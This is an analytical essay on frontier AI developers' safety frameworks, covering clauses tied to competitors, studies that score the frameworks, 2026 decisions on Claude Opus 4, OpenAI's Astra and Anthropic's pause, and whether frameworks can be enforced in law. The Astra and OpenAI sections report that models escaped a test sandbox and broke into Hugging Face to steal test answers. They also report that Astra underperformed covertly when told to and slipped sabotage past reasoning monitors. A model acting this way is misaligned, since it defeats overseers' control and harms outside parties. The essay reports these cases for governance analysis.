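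A different problem arises when two developers both have clauses that let them loosen their safeguards. Suppose developers A and B both have safeguards rated 100, and each may weaken its own as long as its rating stays one point above the other's. If both know the true ratings, neither may weaken its safeguards. If B drops to 60 for unrelated reasons, A may drop to 61, but B cannot then cite A's drop to justify going lower.

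But suppose each developer sees only what the other publishes and underestimates its safeguards by 10%. A thinks B is at 90 and drops to 91. B thinks A is at 82 and drops to 83. A then drops to 76 and B to 69, and each sincerely believes it is still the more careful company. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this if developers can get the evidence they need for it.

Standards can fall even if neither company makes a mistake. Suppose company A's filters against misuse are rated 90 and company B's are rated 70, while B's security is rated 90 and A's is rated 70. If each compares itself with the other on the measure where it leads, A may lower its filters to 71 and B may lower its security to 71. Each would still be ahead on that measure, but neither would have good filters or good security.

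### Does a lone pause help the least careful developer?

The main defence of clauses that depend on competitors is that if a careful developer pauses alone, a careless one may take the lead. Anthropic warns in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, likewise argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

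The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause is and how much safer it makes the developer's own model. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer leads and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful developer has an 80% chance of leading, the overall risk is 12%. If a long pause cut its chance of leading to 50%, the pause would have to reduce the risk when it leads from 10% to below 4% to be worthwhile. If a short pause cut its chance of leading only to 75%, reducing that risk to just over 9% would be enough. The argument therefore justifies refusing to stop for a year much better than it justifies refusing to stop for six weeks.

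There is little evidence that a lone pause is ruinous. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose when it announced a delay in November 2026. Share prices are a poor measure of who will build the best model next year, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Rivals also do not always welcome a chance to race ahead. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's call in September for slower development, though this did not commit them to anything.

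The defence also assumes that a careful developer can improve the others only if it leads. Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences other companies gives some reason to doubt this. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

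Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company could set such an example from second place, and that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead makes others race too. If he is right, the defence overstates what Anthropic would lose by slowing down and leaves out the harm Anthropic causes by trying to stay ahead. A company a few months behind could still do safety research on very capable models. The loss would be more serious if the company fell years behind or could no longer pay for the research.

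### Can each developer cite the other?

Critics of these clauses fear that every developer will justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a less careful competitor. For example, if a careless company released a dangerous model and OpenAI responded by lowering its own safeguards in the same area, Anthropic could cite both companies in its marginal-risk argument, and a developer with a looser policy could then cite all three.

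OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage if it applied them strictly, but each company still judges the safeguards of rivals it competes with for customers. Karpf similarly asks whether the industry as a whole should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed how to slow the race down.

Events so far partly support the critics. OpenAI's loosening clause was in force when the company began to suspect that Astra was Critical, and it responded by tightening its controls. A developer with such a clause is evidently not obliged to use it, or always tempted to.

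Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is better evidence for the critics. The company withdrew its promise to pause because of what competitors might do, before any of them had forced it to. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, so competition weakened only its promises about future models. GovAI worries that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its risk reports. Even so, GovAI prefers an openly conditional policy to keeping the old promise and invoking the footnote, because the footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't".

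GovAI also argues that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push much harder for regulation. Under a common rule, each developer would know what its rivals must do, and inspections could supply the evidence that matching promises need. Amodei and OpenAI both called for shared requirements in November 2026. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross a series of agreed limits, beginning with a check on how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet specified the first limit or what a developer must show to pass the check.

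## Studies that score how much frameworks commit to

Almost every framework mixes firm promises with loose ones, so reading single clauses does not show which framework commits its developer to the most. Several groups have scored whole frameworks to compare them, but the results depend a good deal on what each method counts as a commitment.

### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gives reasons and suggested improvements for each score. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper calls them an aspirational benchmark, so a low score does not mean that a company has done badly compared with other AI companies.

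Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention a subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. "We may consider" is supposed to score lower than "we will". The criteria form four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
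|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
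| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopts the best-scoring provision any of the twelve has for each criterion. It would reach 54%, three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, because its summary uses a lower figure for risk analysis.)

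The gap is widest in governance. Banks already use risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now, but most have not. In risk analysis, even the best parts of the frameworks combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

Companies outside the five leading developers have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% for promising to run new tests every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

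#### Risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally it combines severity with probability, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve frameworks has one in this form.

Meta scored highest on the subject, with only 22%, mainly because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI sets a severity level of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company specifies how likely such harm would have to be for it to refuse to go ahead, so either could put the chance at 5% and release the model without contradicting its own definition.

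#### Pausing

No framework scored above 50% for its commitment to pause. A full score requires a promise to stop whenever safeguards fall short, a process for stopping in time, and a process for withdrawing a released model. Four companies reached 50%, with very different wording:

- OpenAI is to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, but does not cover withdrawing a model.
- Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, promised to pause training. It has since dropped that promise.
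- Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

The equal scores are hard to defend as a measure of how far each company is bound. OpenAI would breach its clause by carrying on, but xAI can't breach its own, which says only what it "may" do. xAI might have earned its credit by covering the shutdown of a running system, which OpenAI left out, but it doesn't promise to carry out that shutdown.

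Pausing also counts for little in the total score. The pause criterion is 20% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of a group worth 25%, or 3.25% of the total. If Stelling and colleagues had cut Anthropic's pause score from 50% to zero after the rewrite of February 2026 and changed nothing else, the company's total would have fallen by 1.6 points, leaving it about level with OpenAI at the top. For readers who care most about whether a company must stop, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total.

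#### Changes between versions

Scoring successive versions by the same criteria works better, because it picks up small edits. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it had sharpened its threshold definitions. Stelling and colleagues compared the texts and found that several had become vaguer:

- The threshold for automated AI research had mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. It now referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
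- One shared cyber threshold replaced two distinct ones that had numerical benchmarks.
- Safety cases that "will be updated" became ones that "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- An "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils.

The researchers lowered Google DeepMind's scores for these edits, though they allow that the company's internal practice may not have changed.

#### What the study cannot measure

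Stelling and colleagues list three main limits of their scoring. They score documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot. They check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Reasonable people could also disagree about many of the scores.

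The study discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the scores are also out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both replaced the versions that SaferAI assessed.

The study concludes that current frameworks serve a company's own learning better than they serve outside accountability. The individual scores fit this conclusion. For example, no framework promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scores above 10% for setting a numerical standard for misuse safeguards.

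### Does OpenAI's framework demand anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined what the framework's text makes people do. They borrowed the idea of an affordance, an action that an object makes possible for someone, and sorted provisions by strength. The strongest provisions *demand* or *refuse* an action and cannot be worked around. Below them are provisions that *request* an action, then those that *encourage* or *discourage* it, and finally those that merely *allow* it.

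They found no demand for any risk evaluation in OpenAI's framework of April 2025. In their reading, the framework:

- requests evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement), leaving 21 of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks from MIT without priority
- encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm
- allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so

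They conclude that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation at all.

The text clearly supports the point about the chief executive, who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The claim about "Medium" models is weaker because it rests on OpenAI's removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in how the framework operated. Removing labels that triggered nothing means the framework still permits such releases, so in the paper's terms it "allows" them. The paper's example, the release of a model called o1, also took place under the previous version of the framework.

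The general conclusion relies on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Although a file cannot force anyone to act, this argument would mean that no wording in any company's framework could count as a demand, and the method could not distinguish a text full of "must" from one full of "may".

Coggins and colleagues do not apply the argument consistently either. They find that the framework *refuses* to let the advisory group block the chief executive, and *refuse* is one of their two strongest categories. If a document can *refuse* something, it should also be able to *demand* something. In practice, the group cannot block the chief executive because he has authority over it, and he would have that authority without the document.

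Their tables of clauses also omit OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold. Its wording makes it the clause most likely to count as a demand. Taking it into account would lead to the narrower conclusion that the framework does contain firm instructions, but that none is guaranteed to hold if the chief executive decides otherwise, unless the board steps in.

Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would do so. They point out that it failed to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, to account in 2023, and add that he co-leads its safety committee. The second point was out of date, because Altman left the committee in September 2024.

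### One clause under two methods

The two studies reached very different results on the board oversight clause in OpenAI's framework. The clause lets a board committee review decisions and require reports, and adds that "Where necessary, the Board may reverse a decision".

| Study | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | A board committee that oversees decisions about risk | 90% |
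| Coggins and colleagues | Whether the text makes the board intervene | "Requests", the second-strongest level |

An older scheme from international law helps explain the difference. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed describing international agreements along three separate dimensions. Obligation is how far the parties are bound. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they call for. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on the others. For instance, a treaty might create a powerful court to apply vague rules.

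OpenAI's clause is uneven in the same way. Obligation is low for the board, which "may" act, and somewhat higher for management, which must supply the reports the committee requires. Precision is low because nothing defines "where necessary". Delegation is moderate because the final decision passes from the chief executive to the directors, but they belong to the same company.

The 90% therefore mostly scores delegation, while "requests" is an attempt to measure obligation. Neither rating quite fits its own study's definitions. By the definitions that Coggins and colleagues use, a sentence saying that the board "may" reverse a decision only allows the reversal and does not request it. On SaferAI's scale, 90% stands for a robust and mature arrangement, which is generous for a clause that mainly describes a power boards ordinarily have over chief executives.

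### Grades from experts

Other researchers have preferred to rely on expert judgement of a few broad questions. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
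| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry it out |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The paper illustrates this with invented frameworks and does not grade real ones.

Keeping the first two questions separate is useful because loose wording affects them in opposite ways. A framework in which every verb was "may" would be easy to follow and impossible to violate, so it could score well on feasibility and compliance. It would score badly on credibility, since following it would not keep anyone safe. A single average would hide this difference. Alaga and colleagues list among the rubric's limitations that it does not weight its criteria and that many of them are hard to measure objectively.

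For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven specialists in AI and its governance grade companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, then averaged their grades. It set no fixed weights within a subject, so each reviewer could emphasize what seemed most important. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

The index describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the advisory group, and Google DeepMind to clarify which internal body can stop a release without the executives' consent. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

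Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework had risen from the C+ it received in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index. Between the two editions, Anthropic gave up its firmest promise and published a more elaborate policy, which reviewers praised for its definitions, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. The rise is small, and the panel had gained a member, so it may mean little. Still, a framework can evidently become more impressive overall while committing the company to less.

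The grades also reflect factors other than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but each received a D-, just below xAI, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. That may be a fair way to assess the companies, but it doesn't measure how far a text binds them.

### Would other raters agree?

The Future of Life Institute ranks the five leading developers in the same order as SaferAI, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the ranking than agreement between two independent studies would be.

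Outsiders cannot see how much the raters in each study disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This process makes the scores consistent with one another, but a different team might have settled on different scores.

Even a high rate of agreement can mislead when most scores are low. Suppose two raters sort 100 clauses into binding and non-binding, each calls 80 of them non-binding, and they agree on 80 clauses overall. They would be expected to agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, would be (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement.

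Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Meta leads Google DeepMind by about three quarters of a point in SaferAI's totals. That lead would have disappeared if the raters had given Meta's pause clause 25% instead of 50%, which would have been reasonable given the words "uniquely enable". Rescoring one clause would not come close to closing the gap between Anthropic at 34% and Cohere at 8%.

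Research on privacy policies offers a way to score vagueness that uses disagreement between readers instead of hiding it. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, sorted vague terms into four types: conditions ("as necessary"), generalisations ("typically"), modal verbs ("may") and imprecise quantities ("some"). To score the terms, they had people compare statements and fitted a statistical model to the choices. In this kind of model, if 80% of readers find clause A vaguer than clause B, A's score is four times B's (80 ÷ 20 = 4).

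People usually find it easier to say which of two sentences is vaguer than to decide whether to score one at 25% or 50%. OpenAI's board clause would probably rank as fairly vague, since it contains both a condition ("where necessary") and a modal verb ("may"). But comparing sentences this way measures only how vague they seem, so it can't show whether a clearly worded promise is lenient or has an exception elsewhere in the document.

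### Length, averages and conduct

Scores based on detail tend to reward long documents. Amazon received 90% for defining its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, naming particular encryption standards. Such detail is useful because an auditor can check whether a company uses a named standard. But a short framework can be stricter. A hypothetical one might consist of a single sentence: "We will not train a more capable model until a government regulator approves it." This would bind a company more tightly than any of the twelve frameworks, yet score zero on most of SaferAI's criteria. The affordance method does not have this bias, because a long document made up only of requests still contains no demands.

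Averages also add up provisions that can cancel one another. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee on risk, and 50% on a separate criterion that takes into account the chief executive's power to act without the committee. That power lowers the average by a few points, but it could decide the outcome of a real dispute. A better way to find out how far a framework binds a company is to pick a decision the company might want to make, such as releasing a model whose safeguards are not ready, and look for the easiest way the text would allow it.

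None of these methods can establish from the text alone whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded cyberattack capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, left those thresholds out.

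The most promising remedy is an audit in which a third party sees confidential documents and talks to key staff, which Alaga and colleagues suggest as one way to apply their rubric. An auditor could learn whether a company had followed a clause when doing so hurt its interests, which can't be learned from close reading alone.

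## What happened when clauses met real decisions

Three times since 2025, a developer has restricted or delayed a valuable model for safety reasons in a situation its framework at least partly covered.

| When | Decision | Text in force | What the text required |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic puts stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Those safeguards, unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold |
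| August–September 2026 | OpenAI restricts work on Astra, rates it Critical and releases it | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Extra safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified its Critical standards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | No pause, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" one |

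### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. They included classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was able to significantly help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established this.

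Under the policy then in force, that doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards, though the decision looked like voluntary caution. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an "affirmative case" that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. Without such a case for Opus 4, it had no basis for keeping the weaker safeguards.

Anthropic still kept a good deal of control. The policy gave no figure for "sufficiently far", so a less careful company could have judged the same test results reassuring enough. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before it had to comply.

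The current policy no longer has this burden of proof. In its risk reports, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but it does not have to assume that it has when the evidence is mixed. This makes little difference for the weapons that Opus 4 raised concerns about, because Anthropic now promises to keep the ASL-3 protections anyway. It could matter for novel weapons, where equally inconclusive tests would not oblige Anthropic to do anything more.

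### Did OpenAI already have a Critical model in July?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyber risk if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

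OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. That forecast was wrong, because OpenAI was still using the April 2025 text when it rated Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which in July 2026 escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought this met OpenAI's Critical threshold. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called that the plain reading but conceded that the phrase "all severity levels"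 left room for dispute. For example, OpenAI might say that a model had to gain control of a computer's operating system to meet the threshold.

That argument works only against the first condition. The second has no such requirement, and an attack that the models planned and carried out by themselves over several days looks much closer to meeting it. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, or that the attack was not novel enough.

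OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. In August it repeated that it had rated Sol High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never rated the unreleased model Critical. Only OpenAI could decide whether a model was Critical, and without that decision the experts could not invoke the clause about halting development.

### What OpenAI paused

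After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause to this incident, which did not involve Astra, rather than to Astra's rating.

The concern about Astra came soon afterwards:

- On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls.
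- On 18 August many of these workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Other training and testing of Astra met the new controls and could continue.
- On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run.
- On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical.
- On 3 September it released the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework does require the extra safeguards during development, even if OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied with the instruction to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

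Some work on Astra continued after 6 August, so OpenAI did not halt development completely. OpenAI could argue that it had already specified its Critical standards when it wrote the new controls, or that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating, by which time the controls were in place.

Both are plausible, but outsiders can't confirm either, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard it settles on. OpenAI also decides when a suspicion becomes a rating, and if it waits until the safeguards are ready, the instruction to halt will have no effect.

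### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it anyway

OpenAI did not choose the easier rating for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

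Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have rated Astra High, and so avoided the halt clause, by citing these results or by arguing that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems.

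OpenAI released Astra under a more general test, which requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The same test applies to a High model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Some of the evidence was strong. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted bait in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

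Other results were worrying. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, such a monitor caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent.

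Under the framework's clause for this situation, the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards has to be "robust to the discovered capability" if the model turns out to be able to undermine them. OpenAI answered that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break security rules, and that monitors which also saw its actions caught every attack on the bait. In other tests, though, Astra sometimes got sabotage past its monitors when told to. Whether the case was robust enough is a matter of judgement, and the clause may not be a requirement, since it appears in a column headed "Potential response".

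The text therefore permitted the release as long as OpenAI was confident in its safeguards. It also made the next release easier. In the framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place, so it could rely largely on the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra when releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, provided they still covered the newer model's risks.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

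Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. GovAI describes the main commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic may also have to obtain an outside review of a risk report, but meeting the threshold did not require it to pause.

The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has evidence that it is clearly ahead or that its rivals are all careful.

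On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company was also delaying the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model a few hours later.

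Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The terms of the training delay also suggest that it was voluntary. The delay was to last at least six weeks, whereas the clause about having a lead would have required Anthropic to wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

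The closest match in the policy is Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic could also have kept to that statement by considering a pause and then deciding against it.

Anthropic's earlier statements make it hard to attribute the pause to the text of its policy. In June the company conceded that a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to developers that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In August it said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had paused, under the same version of the policy as in August. By then Anthropic considered its research threshold met, but the policy did not link a pause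 to meeting that threshold.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as he did in June, so he evidently sees a delay of some weeks as something milder.

The announcement was itself a loosely worded commitment. A pause in "general release" would still allow Anthropic to give a new model to selected customers. Only someone who knows when training would otherwise have begun can check a six-week delay. Starting on 15 March would keep the promise if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 February, but not if it had planned to start on 1 March, and nobody outside the company would know which date was the original.

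### Caution as a free choice

Defenders of discretion can point to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI tightened its controls on a suspicion, and Anthropic held back models when its policy did not require it to. OpenAI could hardly have listed the right measures in April 2025, because the Hugging Face breach later exposed weaknesses in how it isolated and monitored its own research. OpenAI decided it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

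But a company can do more than its framework requires even when the wording is strict. OpenAI could have followed a strict halt clause and still added the new monitoring. Discretion helps only when the best action would break a stricter rule, and the one plausible example here is OpenAI's decision to let some work on Astra continue. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems. A complete halt might have stopped that research too, just when OpenAI needed it.

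A cautious decision is better evidence of a company's character when the company was free to decide otherwise. Suppose a careful company would pause in 90% of such situations and a careless one in 40% (both figures are invented). An observer who initially thought Anthropic equally likely to be either would, after seeing one voluntary pause, put the chance that it was careful at 69% (0.9 ÷ 1.3). If a rule had forced both kinds of company to pause, the decision would have been no evidence of character. By this reasoning, the November pause is stronger evidence about Anthropic's character than the Opus 4 safeguards are, but weaker evidence about its policy. Even so, it is one decision, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so a careless company might have been tempted to pause as well.

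The sample is also skewed because the public mostly learns of such decisions when a company announces them. A developer that judged a dangerous model to be below its threshold would have nothing to announce. Outsiders could ask about OpenAI's unreleased model in July only because the model had attacked another company.

After Anthropic's February rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many people now expected some effort from the company, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". The November pause is evidence against that prediction, but it does not answer critics' deeper complaint that people cannot plan around a choice that a company remains free to reverse.

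The makers of the software that Astra attacked need time to fix flaws before a model that can find them becomes widely available. In 2026 they had 27 days between OpenAI's first public warning about Astra and Astra's release. The framework does not guarantee them even that much time in the future. OpenAI may release a Critical model on the day it announces the rating if it is confident in its safeguards.

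## Whether the law can enforce a framework

Until January 2026, nobody in the United States could sue an AI developer merely for departing from its own safety framework. A plaintiff had to bring an older kind of claim and prove something more, such as a broken contract or a misled investor. California now prohibits large developers from breaking their published frameworks, but only the state's attorney general can sue them for it, so everyone else still depends on the older claims.

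| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue | How vague wording affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | An agreement in which each side gave something, a breach, and a loss | The other party | There may be no definite duty to breach |
| Reliance on a promise | A clear promise, and someone who reasonably relied on it to their cost | The person who relied on it | The claim often fails at once |
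| Deceiving consumers | A statement likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, consumers who lost money | The statement is hard to prove false |
| Securities fraud | An important false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that cost investors money | Investors who traded the shares, and the federal securities regulator | The company can call it puffery |

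### Promises to customers and staff

A framework on a company's website is rarely part of a contract, because the company has not offered it to anyone in particular in exchange for anything. A customer could make the framework binding by writing it into a purchase agreement. A bank, for instance, might require a developer to follow the current version for two years. The developer could still amend its policy during that time, but it would breach the contract if it stopped following the old version. The bank could then normally recover only its own losses, which would be a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

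Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause dangerous training. The researcher would have a stronger case than most people, but Anthropic had also said it could change the policy, so a court might find it unreasonable to rely on the promise lasting. If Anthropic had written "we aim to pause", the claim would probably fail sooner, since California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise. Most people a dangerous model might harm have never read a framework, so they cannot have relied on one.

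Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI nearly tested how firmly a company's stated mission binds it. He claimed that OpenAI had taken his money and then reneged on its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), which left that question open.

A government can negotiate promises that an ordinary citizen could not get. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Negotiating a promise makes clear who can enforce it, but a court would still need more specific terms than that.

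### Deceptive statements to the public

A false statement can violate consumer-protection law even if it is not a promise, and a regulator usually does not have to show that any particular customer relied on it.

Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, accusing it of "falsely assuring users it was safe" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes some of the assurances. OpenAI said that safety is "core to our mission", which would be very hard to disprove. It also advertised to parents that ChatGPT had built-in "always-on teen safety protections", and a court could check whether those protections existed and were always on.

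Statements about the present are also riskier for a company than promises about the future. A company that breaks a promise did not lie if it originally intended to keep it. But if a company says it is monitoring a model and it isn't, the statement is false when it is made.

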